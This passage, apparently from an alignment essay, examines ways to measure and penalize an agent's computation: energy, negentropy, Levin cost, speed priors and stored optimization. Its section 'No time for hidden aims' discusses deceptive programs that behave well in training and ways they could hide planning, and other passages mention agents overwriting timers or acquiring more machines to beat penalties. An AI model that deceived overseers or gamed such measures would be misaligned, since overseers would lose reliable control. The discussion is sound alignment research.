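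Opaque depth does not measure how much hidden reasoning happens in parallel, however. If many agents exchange internal vectors in parallel, the longest chain may be only slightly longer than for one such agent, while the amount of unreadable computation is far greater. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the largest number of FLOPs in any group of models that interact without readable text. Their measure of depth also excludes computers that a model uses through tool calls. A model could write a program with a billion dependent steps, run it and read the answer without changing its measured depth, though its overseers could read the program.

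## Energy as a measure of computation

Tool calls, hidden layers and parallel copies all use electricity, so measuring electricity use accounts for computation that a token count or a depth bound leaves out. The measurement also doesn't depend on which computation we decode from the machine's states, a choice that Wolpert and Korbel leave open. Physics also seems to provide a conversion rate between energy and computation that holds for every machine.

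### The heat of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a machine has to release heat when it erases information. Hanson (1992) sets out the reasoning in *Reversible Agents*. The known laws of physics are very nearly one-to-one, so the exact state of the world at one moment fixes its state at every past and future moment. A machine that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum is not one-to-one, since 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 leave it in the same state. The information about which numbers were added has to survive somewhere else, usually as heat in the surroundings.

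Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, give the amount. If n equally likely states of the machine become m equally likely states, the heat is at least

kT ln(n/m),

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing a bit turns two states into one, so it releases at least kT ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

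Each operation in the delivery round replaces two 32-bit numbers with one, which erases about 32 bits. At Landauer's minimum, trying every order releases 3.7 × 10⁻¹² joules of heat and dynamic programming releases 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The lookup agent copies a stored route into blank memory and does not need to erase anything.

These figures assign an energy to each operation separately. Landauer's minimum for the whole calculation depends only on its input and output. The round has 110 distances, which carry 3,520 bits if every value is equally likely, and specifying one of the 3,628,800 possible orders takes 21.8 bits. A machine that starts with the distances and ends with only the route has lost about 3,498 bits, so it must release at least 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules as heat, whether it used brute force or dynamic programming. The minimum is zero if the machine keeps the distances along with the route.

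### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how a machine can reach that lower figure:

1. Run the computation, and record whatever each step would have destroyed.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards, which uses up the record and restores the starting state.

The laws of physics set no minimum energy for a logical step, because a machine can end up with the input and the answer without having erased anything. The brute-force agent, for example, could perform its 39.9 million operations, copy out the 22 bits that specify the route, and then undo the operations.

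The method takes extra time and memory. In Bennett's first version, the record can take as much memory as the computation takes steps. In 1989 Bennett reduced the memory needed by undoing the work in stages. *Negentropy Overrated?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with a machine that applies a function 128 times in a row. To apply the function twice and clean up, the machine computes the first result, then the second, then reverses the first, which takes three applications instead of two. Every further doubling triples the count, so 128 applications become 3⁷ = 2,187, and *Negentropy Overrated?* puts the memory at 11 times what a single application needs. According to Condon and colleagues, nobody knows whether every computation has a reversible version that increases neither time nor memory by more than a constant factor.

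Reversible machines also have to run slowly. Hanson notes that each instruction loses energy to friction in inverse proportion to the time allowed for it. Engineers have made progress on reversible hardware, but it is not ready for widespread use. A machine that reuses its memory must also eventually erase old inputs.

### Computers that have to finish

Even erasing a bit need not waste energy for good. Imagine a single gas particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. Pushing a piston slowly down to the middle erases the bit, because the particle must now be in the bottom half. This releases heat, but letting the piston rise slowly afterwards recovers all the work. If we push the piston quickly, we can't recover all of it. Physicists call the unrecoverable part entropy production:

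entropy production = heat released ÷ kT − drop in the machine's own entropy.

The second law of thermodynamics implies that this is never negative. Stochastic thermodynamics, which studies systems far from equilibrium, shows that it is always positive for real computers. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call Landauer's bound "almost useless" for such machines, because a process can reach the bound only if nothing constrains how the process works.

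A deadline is one constraint. If p is the probability of each state at the start and p′ its probability at the end,

entropy production ≥ (sum over states of |p − p′|)² ÷ (2 × average number of jumps between physical states).

For a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and ends as 0, the sum is 1. If the bit jumps 100 times on average during the erasure, the minimum loss is 0.005 kT, which is negligible compared with Landauer's 0.69 kT. If there is time for only one jump on average, the loss is at least 0.5 kT.

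A device also wastes energy on inputs that it does not suit. Suppose an ideal eraser suits bits that are 0 nine times out of ten. In units of kT ln 2, it releases 0.15 for each 0 and 3.32 for each 1. If half the bits turn out to be 1, it releases 1.74 on average, although an eraser built for those bits would release only 1. The difference of 0.74 is the mismatch cost. In general it equals

D(p, q) − D(p′, q′),

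where p is the actual distribution of inputs, q is the one that the device suits best, p′ and q′ are the distributions that these lead to, and D measures how far the first distribution departs from the second.

Clocked chips can't avoid this dissipation because they repeat the same physical process in every cycle while the distribution of their states keeps changing, so the process can't be optimal for every cycle. In *Strengthened second law for periodic processes*, Schaefer, Ansbacher and colleagues (2026) derived a minimum entropy production that depends only on the machine's logical rule and starting distribution, so it applies to any hardware. Over two or more cycles, this minimum is above zero unless the rule is reversible or leaves the starting distribution unchanged. When they compared small automata that all test whether a binary number is divisible by three, the minimum over long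 runs rose with the number of redundant states.

This minimum is a nearly useless measure of effort, however, because it hardly grows with the length of the computation. Schaefer and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed 2 log S + log N + 1 for a machine with S states that runs for N cycles. For a machine with 1,000 bits of memory that runs for a billion cycles, the limit is about 2,030 bits. Running a thousand times as long raises the limit by only 10 bits.

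The energy a circuit uses also depends on how its gates are wired. Suppose a circuit has to report whether n random bits are all 1, using only AND gates that preserve their inputs and gates that erase. Condon and colleagues prove that a shallow tree of gates produces entropy in proportion to n, while a chain of gates, whose depth grows in proportion to n, produces only a constant amount. After a few inputs the chain's running result is almost certainly 0, and erasing a bit that is almost certainly 0 produces almost no entropy. Penalising energy use could therefore favour long serial chains, which a penalty on depth would discourage. The result for the chain assumes ideal gates that work infinitely slowly.

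Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019), in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, found an even looser link between heat and effort. They considered an idealized machine that wastes nothing when its program is a string of random bits. On a program x, it releases

kT ln 2 × (length of x − description length of the output),

up to a constant. Running time does not appear in the formula. The shortest program for any output releases a bounded amount of heat, even if it runs for a trillion years. If dynamic programming takes much more code than brute force, it would release more heat on this machine, despite doing a thousandth of the work.

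However, Kolchinsky and Wolpert also prove that the more information is needed to recover the input from the output, the more heat any machine that someone could actually build must release, unless its input-output rule or the pattern of heat it releases on different inputs is more complex. A device could erase one particular long string almost without heat if its designer had built that string into it, so a low energy reading may only mean that the information was built into the design.

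### What chips and AI systems use

Real chips are far from all of these limits. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) puts recent Nvidia processors at about 10⁻¹¹ joules per 32-bit operation, a hundred million times Landauer's figure, and attributes the gap to error correction, clocking and other overheads. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) adds that today's components are still very large by the standards of thermal physics. Ribosomes, which translate genetic code into proteins, come closer, within a factor of about ten of the bound, according to Wolpert and colleagues.

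At 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, the delivery agents and the 10-billion-parameter language model from earlier compare as follows.

| Task | Operations | Landauer's minimum (joules) | Current chips (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 40,989 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Brute force | 39,916,799 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹² | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One token of text | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 |
| An answer of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 200 |

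Measurements of working systems give figures of a similar size. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. The AI chips used about 58% of this, the processors and memory of the host machines 25%, idle machines kept ready for a surge in demand 10%, and cooling and other building overheads 8%. The median prompt a year earlier had used 33 times as much energy.

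### Watts per intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, proposes a ratio that combines energy with performance. A system's intelligence I is its weighted score on a fixed set of tasks, and its watts per intelligence is

Φ = P ÷ I,

where P is the average power it draws. If the system performs N irreversible bit operations over a time τ, and its hardware uses F times Landauer's minimum for each, then P = F × N × kT ln 2 ÷ τ. Perrier further assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to irreversible operations, so that I ≤ αN for some constant α. Dividing the first by the second gives the main bound:

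Φ ≥ F × kT ln 2 ÷ (α × τ).

The bound is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, which Perrier justifies by arguing that planning irreversibly merges imagined futures and overwrites memories. But Bennett's method can reverse such steps once the agent has copied out its decision. Stored answers are also a problem, because the lookup agent scores as well as the others with hardly any operations. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the approach generalizes.

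A follow-up paper, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026), shows how much stored structure can reduce the energy a computation needs. It considers a family of logic puzzles with 100 yes-or-no variables, whose solutions all lie in a set of 1,024 combinations. Searching all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations would take 3.6 × 10¹⁸ joules on hardware that uses a billion times Landauer's minimum. That is about twice the 485 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency estimates the world's data centres used in 2025. On the same hardware, a solver that already knows the set needs 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules. If the training examples leave about 600 bits of the set's description unknown, the minimum energy for storing those bits is only 2 × 10⁻⁹ joules.

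Like Yudkowsky's bits per unit of resources, Φ rewards efficient optimization, so minimizing it would not make an agent mild.

### An agent that pays for its electricity

Energy's main practical advantage over the other measures is that an operator can limit it without understanding the software. A computer on a one-kilowatt supply, at 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, cannot exceed 10¹⁴ operations a second, whatever program it runs. The operator can also put the meter on a supply cable outside the machine, where a program can't overwrite it the way the agents writing GPU code overwrote their timers.

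Metering an agent's energy use attributes computation by location, so it misses computation the agent runs on rented servers. It also includes idle power, so a machine that waits all night adds to the total without thinking. Similarly, a human brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as in hard thought.

An energy penalty meant to limit an agent's thinking can increase it if the penalty also covers the energy used for acting. Suppose the delivery van is electric and uses 900,000 joules per kilometre. If the penalty covers the van's energy as well as the agent's own, driving one metre less saves more energy than two million brute-force searches use. The penalty then encourages the agent to search harder for the shortest route. Metering the computer separately solves this for a van, but a coding agent does its thinking and much of its acting on the same chips.

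Energy also fails the invariance test, because the same computation takes less energy on each new generation of hardware. The energy used by Gemini's median prompt fell 33-fold. If the energy per draw in the stopping problem fell by the same factor and the price per joule stayed fixed, the bar would rise from 0.8 to about 0.965 and the average search would grow from 5 plans to 29.

An agent that could influence its own hardware would have reason to make it more energy-efficient, first with efficient chips and later with reversible ones. Reversible hardware loses less energy to friction when it runs more slowly, so the agent could spread its search over ten times as many processors, run each at a tenth of the speed, and finish at the same time with a tenth of the friction loss. The agent would therefore gain by acquiring more machines, as it would under a penalty on clock time.

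### Charging for negentropy

A commenter on *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post about penalizing agents for their thinking, wrote that the system would be "genuinely bounded" if the penalty were based on negentropy instead of computation time or energy. Negentropy is the capacity to do irreversible work. A machine that turns electricity into heat conserves energy but uses up the potential to increase entropy.

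Measuring negentropy instead of energy would prevent an agent from lowering its measured computation by running somewhere cold. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 3 kelvin is about a hundredth of the minimum at room temperature. A negentropy measure would divide the heat released by the temperature, so each erased bit would count as at least one bit at any temperature.

At a fixed temperature, measuring computation by negentropy instead of energy would make little difference on today's hardware. Hanson expected the average loss per logic operation to fall below one bit by 2015, but chips still operate so far above Landauer's bound that they waste nearly all the negentropy they use. When the temperature is fixed, the negentropy wasted is proportional to the energy dissipated.

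On reversible hardware, energy use would no longer indicate how much an agent computes. Hanson's paper is a preliminary survey of what such an agent would still need negentropy for. Some goals use negentropy in themselves, such as building a bridge that has lower entropy than its materials. An agent that runs indefinitely in a finite memory has to erase something occasionally. Messages between nearby agents can use little negentropy, because the sender and receiver can undo them together. The largest use is probably observing a world that changes before the agent has finished undoing the computation based on its observations.

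Suppose traffic changes the distances while the delivery agent is still reversing its search. The agent needs a copy of the old distances to finish, and must then erase that copy. It erases at most 3,520 bits, because the number of bits depends on how much the agent observed. Erasing the copy would therefore take no more energy for an agent that had tried every order of deliveries than for one that had tried ten.

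*Negentropy Overrated?* argues that even an unlimited supply of negentropy allows only a small polynomial increase in computation, and that time and memory are the real limits. On this view, a reversible computer could simulate a vast civilization for an immense time to produce a one-terabyte document, and would need to create only a terabyte's worth of entropy. One critic there replied that correcting hardware errors generates heat, and that a machine which must run backwards accurately needs a very low error rate. Each step therefore does generate some heat, but the amount depends on how reliable the components are, so a capable agent could reduce it by building better ones.

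A negentropy budget would therefore limit how much an agent can change the world and how much of a changing world it can track. This could help limit an agent's impact, but it would hardly restrict a search through plans that ends with one short answer. In the delivery round, driving one metre turns 900 joules into heat, which uses about 3 × 10²³ bits of negentropy. A reversible search that tries every delivery order need only leave behind the 22 bits that specify the route.

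## Program length plus running time

The 22 bits measure how much it takes to specify the route, regardless of the work that went into finding it. Algorithmic information theory extends this idea to anything a computer can output by means of description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity. On a fixed reference machine U, the description length of an object x is

K(x) = the minimum length of p, over all programs p with U(p) = x.

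A short program can print a string of a million ones, but almost certainly no short program can print the results of a million coin flips, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can be printed by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) explains that the choice of reference machine changes K by at most an additive constant. A second machine with an interpreter for U's programs can run any of them by loading the interpreter first, so its shortest program for an object is longer than U's by at most the interpreter's length. This constant matters little for an object of a billion bits, but it can decide the result for a 22-bit route, because an interpreter may take thousands of bits and a machine with the route built in could print it from a one-bit program.

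Description length is uncomputable because, to know that a program is the shortest, we would have to know whether any shorter one that is still running will ever halt with the right output. Gregory Chaitin also proved that every formal proof system has a limit L, and that the system can't prove that any particular string has a description length greater than L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) notes that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while leading AI models store terabytes. A designer who penalized description length would therefore have to use the length of the shortest known program.

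Program length alone is also a poor measure of effort, because a program of a few lines can run for longer than its hardware lasts. The instructions for trying every order of stops are the same for any number of stops, but 100 stops can be ordered in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways.

### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin's remedy was to add the logarithm of the running time. The Levin cost of x is

Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p that produce x, of (length of p) + log₂(running time of p).

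The logarithm comes from a method that Levin devised for solving problems without knowing which program to use. With two candidate programs, we can run both at half speed and take the first answer, which takes at most twice as long as the faster program would alone. Levin's universal search does this with all programs at once, and gives a program of length L a share 2⁻ᴸ of the time:

1. In phase i, run every program of up to i bits, and allow a program of length L exactly 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps. In phase 20, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps, a 15-bit program gets 32, and a 20-bit program gets one.
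2. Whenever a program halts, check its output, and stop if it solves the problem.
3. If no program succeeds, start phase i + 1, in which each program runs for twice as long.

Suppose no program is the beginning of another. The programs' shares of the time then add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and the phases through i take fewer than 2ⁱ⁺¹ in total. A program of length L that needs t steps finishes in the first phase where 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ is at least t, or equivalently where i is at least L + log₂ t. Leaving out the checking, the whole search therefore takes about t × 2ᴸ steps, to within a factor of four. The logarithm of that is L + log₂ t, so an object's Levin cost is roughly the logarithm of the time universal search needs to produce it. Making a program one bit longer halves its share of the time, which delays its answer as much as doubling its running time.

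Universal search needs a quick way to check answers. It could easily check that a delivery round is shorter than 50 kilometres, but checking that no shorter round exists may be as hard as finding one. The factor 2ᴸ is a bigger obstacle because it is about 10¹²⁰ for a 400-bit program. Hutter's fastest algorithm, described earlier, avoids this factor but has an even larger additive constant.

Unlike description length, Levin cost is computable, because we can run universal search until x appears. This takes exponential time in the worst case. Theorists believe no polynomial-time method exists, but *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) lists proving this as a long-standing open problem. The paper also defines newer variants. One fixes the time limit in advance and minimizes only the program's length. Another lets the program flip coins, as long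 as it produces x with probability at least two thirds, which would suit agents that act partly at random.

### What the delivery agents would pay

An object's Levin cost doesn't depend on which agent produced it. To compare agents, we need the same sum for the program that each agent actually runs. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) calls this sum the program's Kt-cost. The distances between stops don't count towards the Kt-cost here, because every agent receives them as input.

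Running time adds 25.3 bits to the total for brute force and 15.3 bits for dynamic programming. The 970-fold reduction in operations therefore lowers the total by as much as shortening the program by about 10 bits, little more than one character of text. Running time adds almost nothing for the lookup agent, but its program has to contain the route, which takes about 21.8 bits.

The totals depend on program length. Suppose brute force takes 400 bits of code, dynamic programming takes 600, and the lookup agent takes 20 bits of code plus ten steps to read out each route.

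| Agent | Kt-cost of one round (bits) | Kt-cost of 1,000 different rounds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 425 | 435 |
| Dynamic programming | 615 | 625 |
| Lookup | 45 | 21,824 |

For a single round, storing the answer gives by far the lowest total of program length and running time. From the nineteenth round on, storing the answers gives a higher total than brute force. Including the length of stored answers is this measure's main advantage over counting operations, which would attribute almost no computation to the lookup agent however many routes it had memorized.

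The advantage disappears if we count the stored table's Levin cost, which is a minimum over all programs that produce the table. Given the distances, the brute-force program can regenerate all 1,000 routes, so the table's Levin cost is at most 435 bits, although the file takes up 21,800. The same applies to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that its rules and training algorithm are simple to describe, while its trained network takes up megabytes. If a short program can repeat the training exactly, the network's Levin cost is at most the length of that program plus the logarithm of the training time, which is only about 76 bits for 10²³ operations.

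The table also shows that large differences in the number of operations have little effect on the total. Brute force has a lower total than dynamic programming in both columns. With twenty stops, it takes about 270 billion times as many operations, but its time term is only 38 bits larger, far less than the 200 extra bits of code that dynamic programming needs. A reference machine with a built-in instruction for dynamic programming could reverse the order. If moving to another machine squared every operation count, each time term would double.

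### Priors that favour fast programs

The same trade-off between length and time appears in theories of prediction. A prior is a predictor's probability distribution before it sees any data. Ray Solomonoff's prior gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which is the chance of producing the program by choosing each bit with a fair coin flip. This prior ignores running time and is uncomputable.

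*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* introduces Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior. Under this prior, the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute is inversely proportional to t. To sample from it, we toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, we run a machine for up to 2ⁱ steps. Each time the machine needs the next bit of its program, we toss the coin to supply one and halve the step limit.

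Filan and colleagues proposed a version based directly on Levin cost. The two priors weight a program of length L and running time t as follows, up to a constant factor:

Filan and colleagues: 2⁻ᴸ ÷ t

Schmidhuber: 2⁻²ᴸ ÷ t

Doubling the running time halves the weight in both. An extra bit of program halves the weight in the first and quarters it in the second, which is Schmidhuber's. One extra bit therefore lowers Schmidhuber's weight as much as a fourfold increase in running time, so the work that dynamic programming saves makes up for only about five extra bits of code.

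Both priors predict well in theory. If a deterministic program can generate a sequence in polynomial time, the number of wrong predictions grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for random sequences under their own prior, but leave open whether one holds for Schmidhuber's. They show, however, that no polynomial-time method can compute either prior, even approximately. If one could, a fast program could run it at every step and output whichever symbol had the lower predicted probability. The predictor would then be wrong every time on a sequence that is quick to generate, which contradicts the bound on its errors. The algorithms they give take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for their own.

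### Separate caps on length and time

Adding length and time together lets an agent make up for a huge running time with a slightly shorter program. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, caps the two separately. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision, runs them all, and acts on the best output. By contrast, the theory of an ideal agent doesn't limit its time. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that such an agent finds the travelling salesman problem trivial if it already knows the distances, because it performs a complete search internally.

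Separate caps on program length and running time can exclude every delivery agent except the one that uses dynamic programming, but a cap on Kt-cost can't. With 1,000 rounds to plan, a limit of 1,000 bits excludes the lookup table, and a limit of 100,000 operations per round excludes brute force. Dynamic programming has a Kt-cost of 625 bits and brute force has one of 435, so any cap on Kt-cost that allows dynamic programming also allows brute force.

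However, AIXItl's caps apply to each candidate program, not to the search among them. Running every candidate takes about 2ˡ × t steps per decision. At l = 1,000, that is more than 10³⁰¹ times as many steps as running a single candidate. To limit the whole agent's computation, a designer would have to apply the time cap to the search as well.

### No time for hidden aims

Some alignment researchers hope that favouring fast programs could also prevent deception, where training produces a program that behaves well only until it can safely pursue its own aims. The forum post *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* argues that a deceptive program needs more computation than an honest one, because it has to do everything the honest one does to score well, and must also plan its deception and check whether it is still in training. If training favours the faster of two programs that score equally,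 it should select the honest one.

The post distinguishes a limit on the most computation a program can use on any task from a penalty on the average amount it uses. Suppose half of all tasks need 1,000 steps and the other half need 100. A program could spend 900 steps on hidden planning in every easy task and stay within a limit of 1,000. This would raise its average from 550 steps to 1,000, so a penalty on the average would increase. But a program that plans on only one task in 10,000 raises its average by 0.09 steps, or 0.016%, which random variation in training could easily hide.

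The post itself raises several objections. A program with memory can work out its deception once and store the conclusion. A penalty on serial steps doesn't count planning that happens in parallel. If training rewards a network for answering from an early layer, a deceptive network could put off a key step and so get more time to compute. The fastest program for a task might even be deceptive, though the author thinks this unlikely.

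The fastest program might also be a lookup table that fails on any new input. The author suggests testing programs on new kinds of input during training. A commenter replied that most of the programs that passed would still be lookup tables, with just enough extra entries to pass. This objection seems to me the most damaging, because it applies even to honest programs.

Levin's measure weakens the argument further because it counts only the logarithm of running time. A program that spends half its time on hidden planning takes twice as long as a similar program without it, which adds one bit to its Levin complexity. The extra code for deception would probably add more than that. But the post also notes that simple programs may be more likely to be deceptive, so it isn't clear that favouring short programs would help.

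### What a bounded observer can see

An overseer may have to estimate an agent's Levin complexity from its output, but a short, fast program can produce output that looks very complicated. For example, a pseudorandom generator can turn a 256-bit key into a billion bits. Those bits have low Levin complexity because producing them takes only the generator's code and the key, plus a few dozen bits to account for running time. If the generator is secure, no polynomial-time observer without the key can tell its output from coin flips, so an overseer using a compression program would estimate the description length at about a billion bits.

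Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer with limited time. Among all probability models that run within a time limit T, take the program P that minimizes

(length of P) + (average number of bits needed to encode the data using P).

The first term, called epiplexity, measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second, time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer. The pseudorandom string has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy.

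They tested the idea on cellular automata of the same kind as Rule 110, training language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 with longer training. Rule 54 had by far the most epiplexity. But all three rules take eight bits to specify and the same number of cell updates to simulate directly. Epiplexity thus measures what someone can learn from data, and is a poor measure of the effort that went into producing them. It would also be hard to use as a penalty because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes, current ways of estimating it don't provide a low-compute signal for each batch of training data.

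A measure closer to effort comes from Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a lucky guess can make a hard problem look easy. They define the proper time of a result as

the minimum, over runs that reach it, of (length of the run) ÷ (probability of the run).

Suppose the only way to find a secret string of n bits is to try all 2ⁿ possibilities. A machine that guesses the first k bits has 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings left to try, but it guesses correctly with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so its running time divided by that probability is still 2ⁿ. Similarly, if a model has one chance in 1,000 of writing a particular 1,000-token solution, the proper time for that solution is a million tokens. The logarithm of proper time has the same form as Levin cost, with the negative log probability of the run in place of the length of the program.

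Training can reduce proper time by making successful runs more likely. Achille and Soatto show that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up is about equal to the information the training data share with the solution, so twenty shared bits can make the search about a million times faster. They also argue that a system with unlimited computation and no penalty on time can solve problems by brute force without learning, whereas a system that minimizes time has to learn. Penalizing time would therefore encourage an agent to become better at finding solutions, including extreme ones.

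### Instructions in files and searches for half a point

If an agent is scored on the length of its program, it can shorten the program by keeping its instructions somewhere else. The program might only open a certain file and follow the instructions in it, which takes perhaps 100 bits even if the file holds a million. The length that remains corresponds to the conditional description length K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar effect in simulated market data, where the measured structure can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code. To prevent an agent from moving its instructions elsewhere, a designer would have to count everything the agent reads as part of its program, including the distances between the stops and a web page it consulted once.

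The logarithm creates a separate problem because it penalizes each further step less than the one before. In the stopping problem, suppose one plan in a million is an exploit worth 10 points and the rest are worth at most 1. If the penalty is 0.02 points per draw, the agent would lose about 20,000 points on average finding an exploit, so it settles for an ordinary plan after about five draws. If the penalty is instead 0.02 points per doubling of the number of draws, it would lose about 0.4 points, so an agent that knew such plans existed would keep searching until it found one.

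Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) warn in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that "hyperactive" agents can exploit measures that instead divide the score by the running time. By acting extremely fast and at random, these agents earn a small reward in so little time that the ratio is enormous. Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent a fixed time budget and average its reward over completed games.

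Counting running time logarithmically also favours combining many jobs into one long run. A thousand separate jobs of a million steps each would add 20 bits apiece for time, or 20,000 bits in all, while a single process that did all of them would add 30. After a trillion steps, another trillion would add one bit, so the agent would lower its total by never shutting down between tasks.

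## Work done in advance and stored in weights

The lookup agent's stored route is useless once a distance changes. A neural network trained on many solved rounds can suggest a good route in one quick pass, even for distances that never came up in training. Most of the work behind that route took place during training, before the agent had to decide.

### Searching now or having searched earlier

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Conjecture, 2022) distinguishes direct from amortized optimization, using terms borrowed from statistics. Direct optimization is search at the moment of decision. A chess program that builds a tree of moves from the current position does this, and it can search to any depth given enough time. Amortized optimization learns a function from situations to good actions, then applies it to new situations. Learning the function takes a lot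 of computation but applying it takes little, so the average computation per use falls with each use. "Stored optimization" is a plainer name for amortized optimization that also covers tables and files.

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives a formal version. Let x be a situation, y a possible answer, and f(y; x) the cost of giving that answer in that situation. A direct optimizer finds

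y*(x) = the y that minimizes f(y; x)

separately for each x. An amortized optimizer trains a model ŷ so that ŷ(x) is close to y*(x) for the situations likely to come up. Engineers can train the model on solved examples, or have it minimize the average of f(ŷ(x); x) without any. Amos calls the model fully amortized if it never consults f after training, and semi-amortized if it does, for instance by making a first guess and improving it in a few steps. In one test, a trained model solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

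Many strong systems combine direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, searched a tree of moves, using trained networks to propose moves and evaluate positions. Beren's follow-up post, "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation", treats the two kinds of optimization as ends of a spectrum, which suits such mixtures better than a strict division.

### Chess without search

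In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a network can store. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take about 24 years to compute one after another. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without examining any replies.

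The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost games but programs play on, ratings from the two groups are hard to compare, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks grandmasters because nobody has tested one in slow games. The network's play also used some search. It tended to drift between plans in winning positions, so when it gave each of its top five moves a chance of winning above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check those estimates and, if they held, choose among the five moves.

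The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorized positions can't explain the results.

The network reads 79 tokens for each of roughly 30 legal moves, so choosing a move takes about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOPs by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. Training, usually estimated at six operations per parameter per token, took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, equivalent to about four billion moves of play, excluding Stockfish's 24 years of computing time.

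Later networks do more in one pass. Monroe and colleagues' network picks its move from a single evaluation of the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network playing without search won all five games against a person rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues took a network that had learned to imitate Leela's search and trained it further through self-play, again without search. About 2,000 training steps raised its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, and it played at least as well as before. Training on puzzles alone improved its tactics most but lowered its rating by about 260 points.

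Search still makes these engines much stronger. Braun's small engine had a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the rating of a much larger Leela network rose from 2,292 to 2,858 with 400 searches.

### How much thinking does training replace?

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured an exchange rate between training and search. The game was Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks through self-play and tested them with search trees of different sizes, from 1 node up to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training computation replaced about fifteen times as much computation during play, until the search was down to a single node. If T is the training computation and R the computation per decision, playing strength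 therefore stays the same as long as

T¹·¹⁸ × R

stays constant. Jones was surprised that the two substitute for each other so easily, since a search has to solve only one position while training has to prepare for all of them. For language models, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) cites a similar hypothesis from 2023, by Villalobos and Atkinson, that performance stays level if training doubles and run-time computation halves.

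An agent that makes N decisions uses T + N × R in total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one FLOP of training helps with all N decisions, while one FLOP of thinking helps with only one. Minimizing the total at Jones's exchange rate gives

T = 1.18 × N × R,

so training should take slightly more computation than all the decisions together. If the number of decisions rises a hundredfold, the cheapest way to keep the same strength is to train with about eight times as much computation and spend a twelfth as much on each decision. A widely used agent may therefore think very little per decision simply because that is cheaper. Actual spending is of a similar order. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites reports that running finished models took 60% of Google's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and 65% for Meta's language model in 2022.

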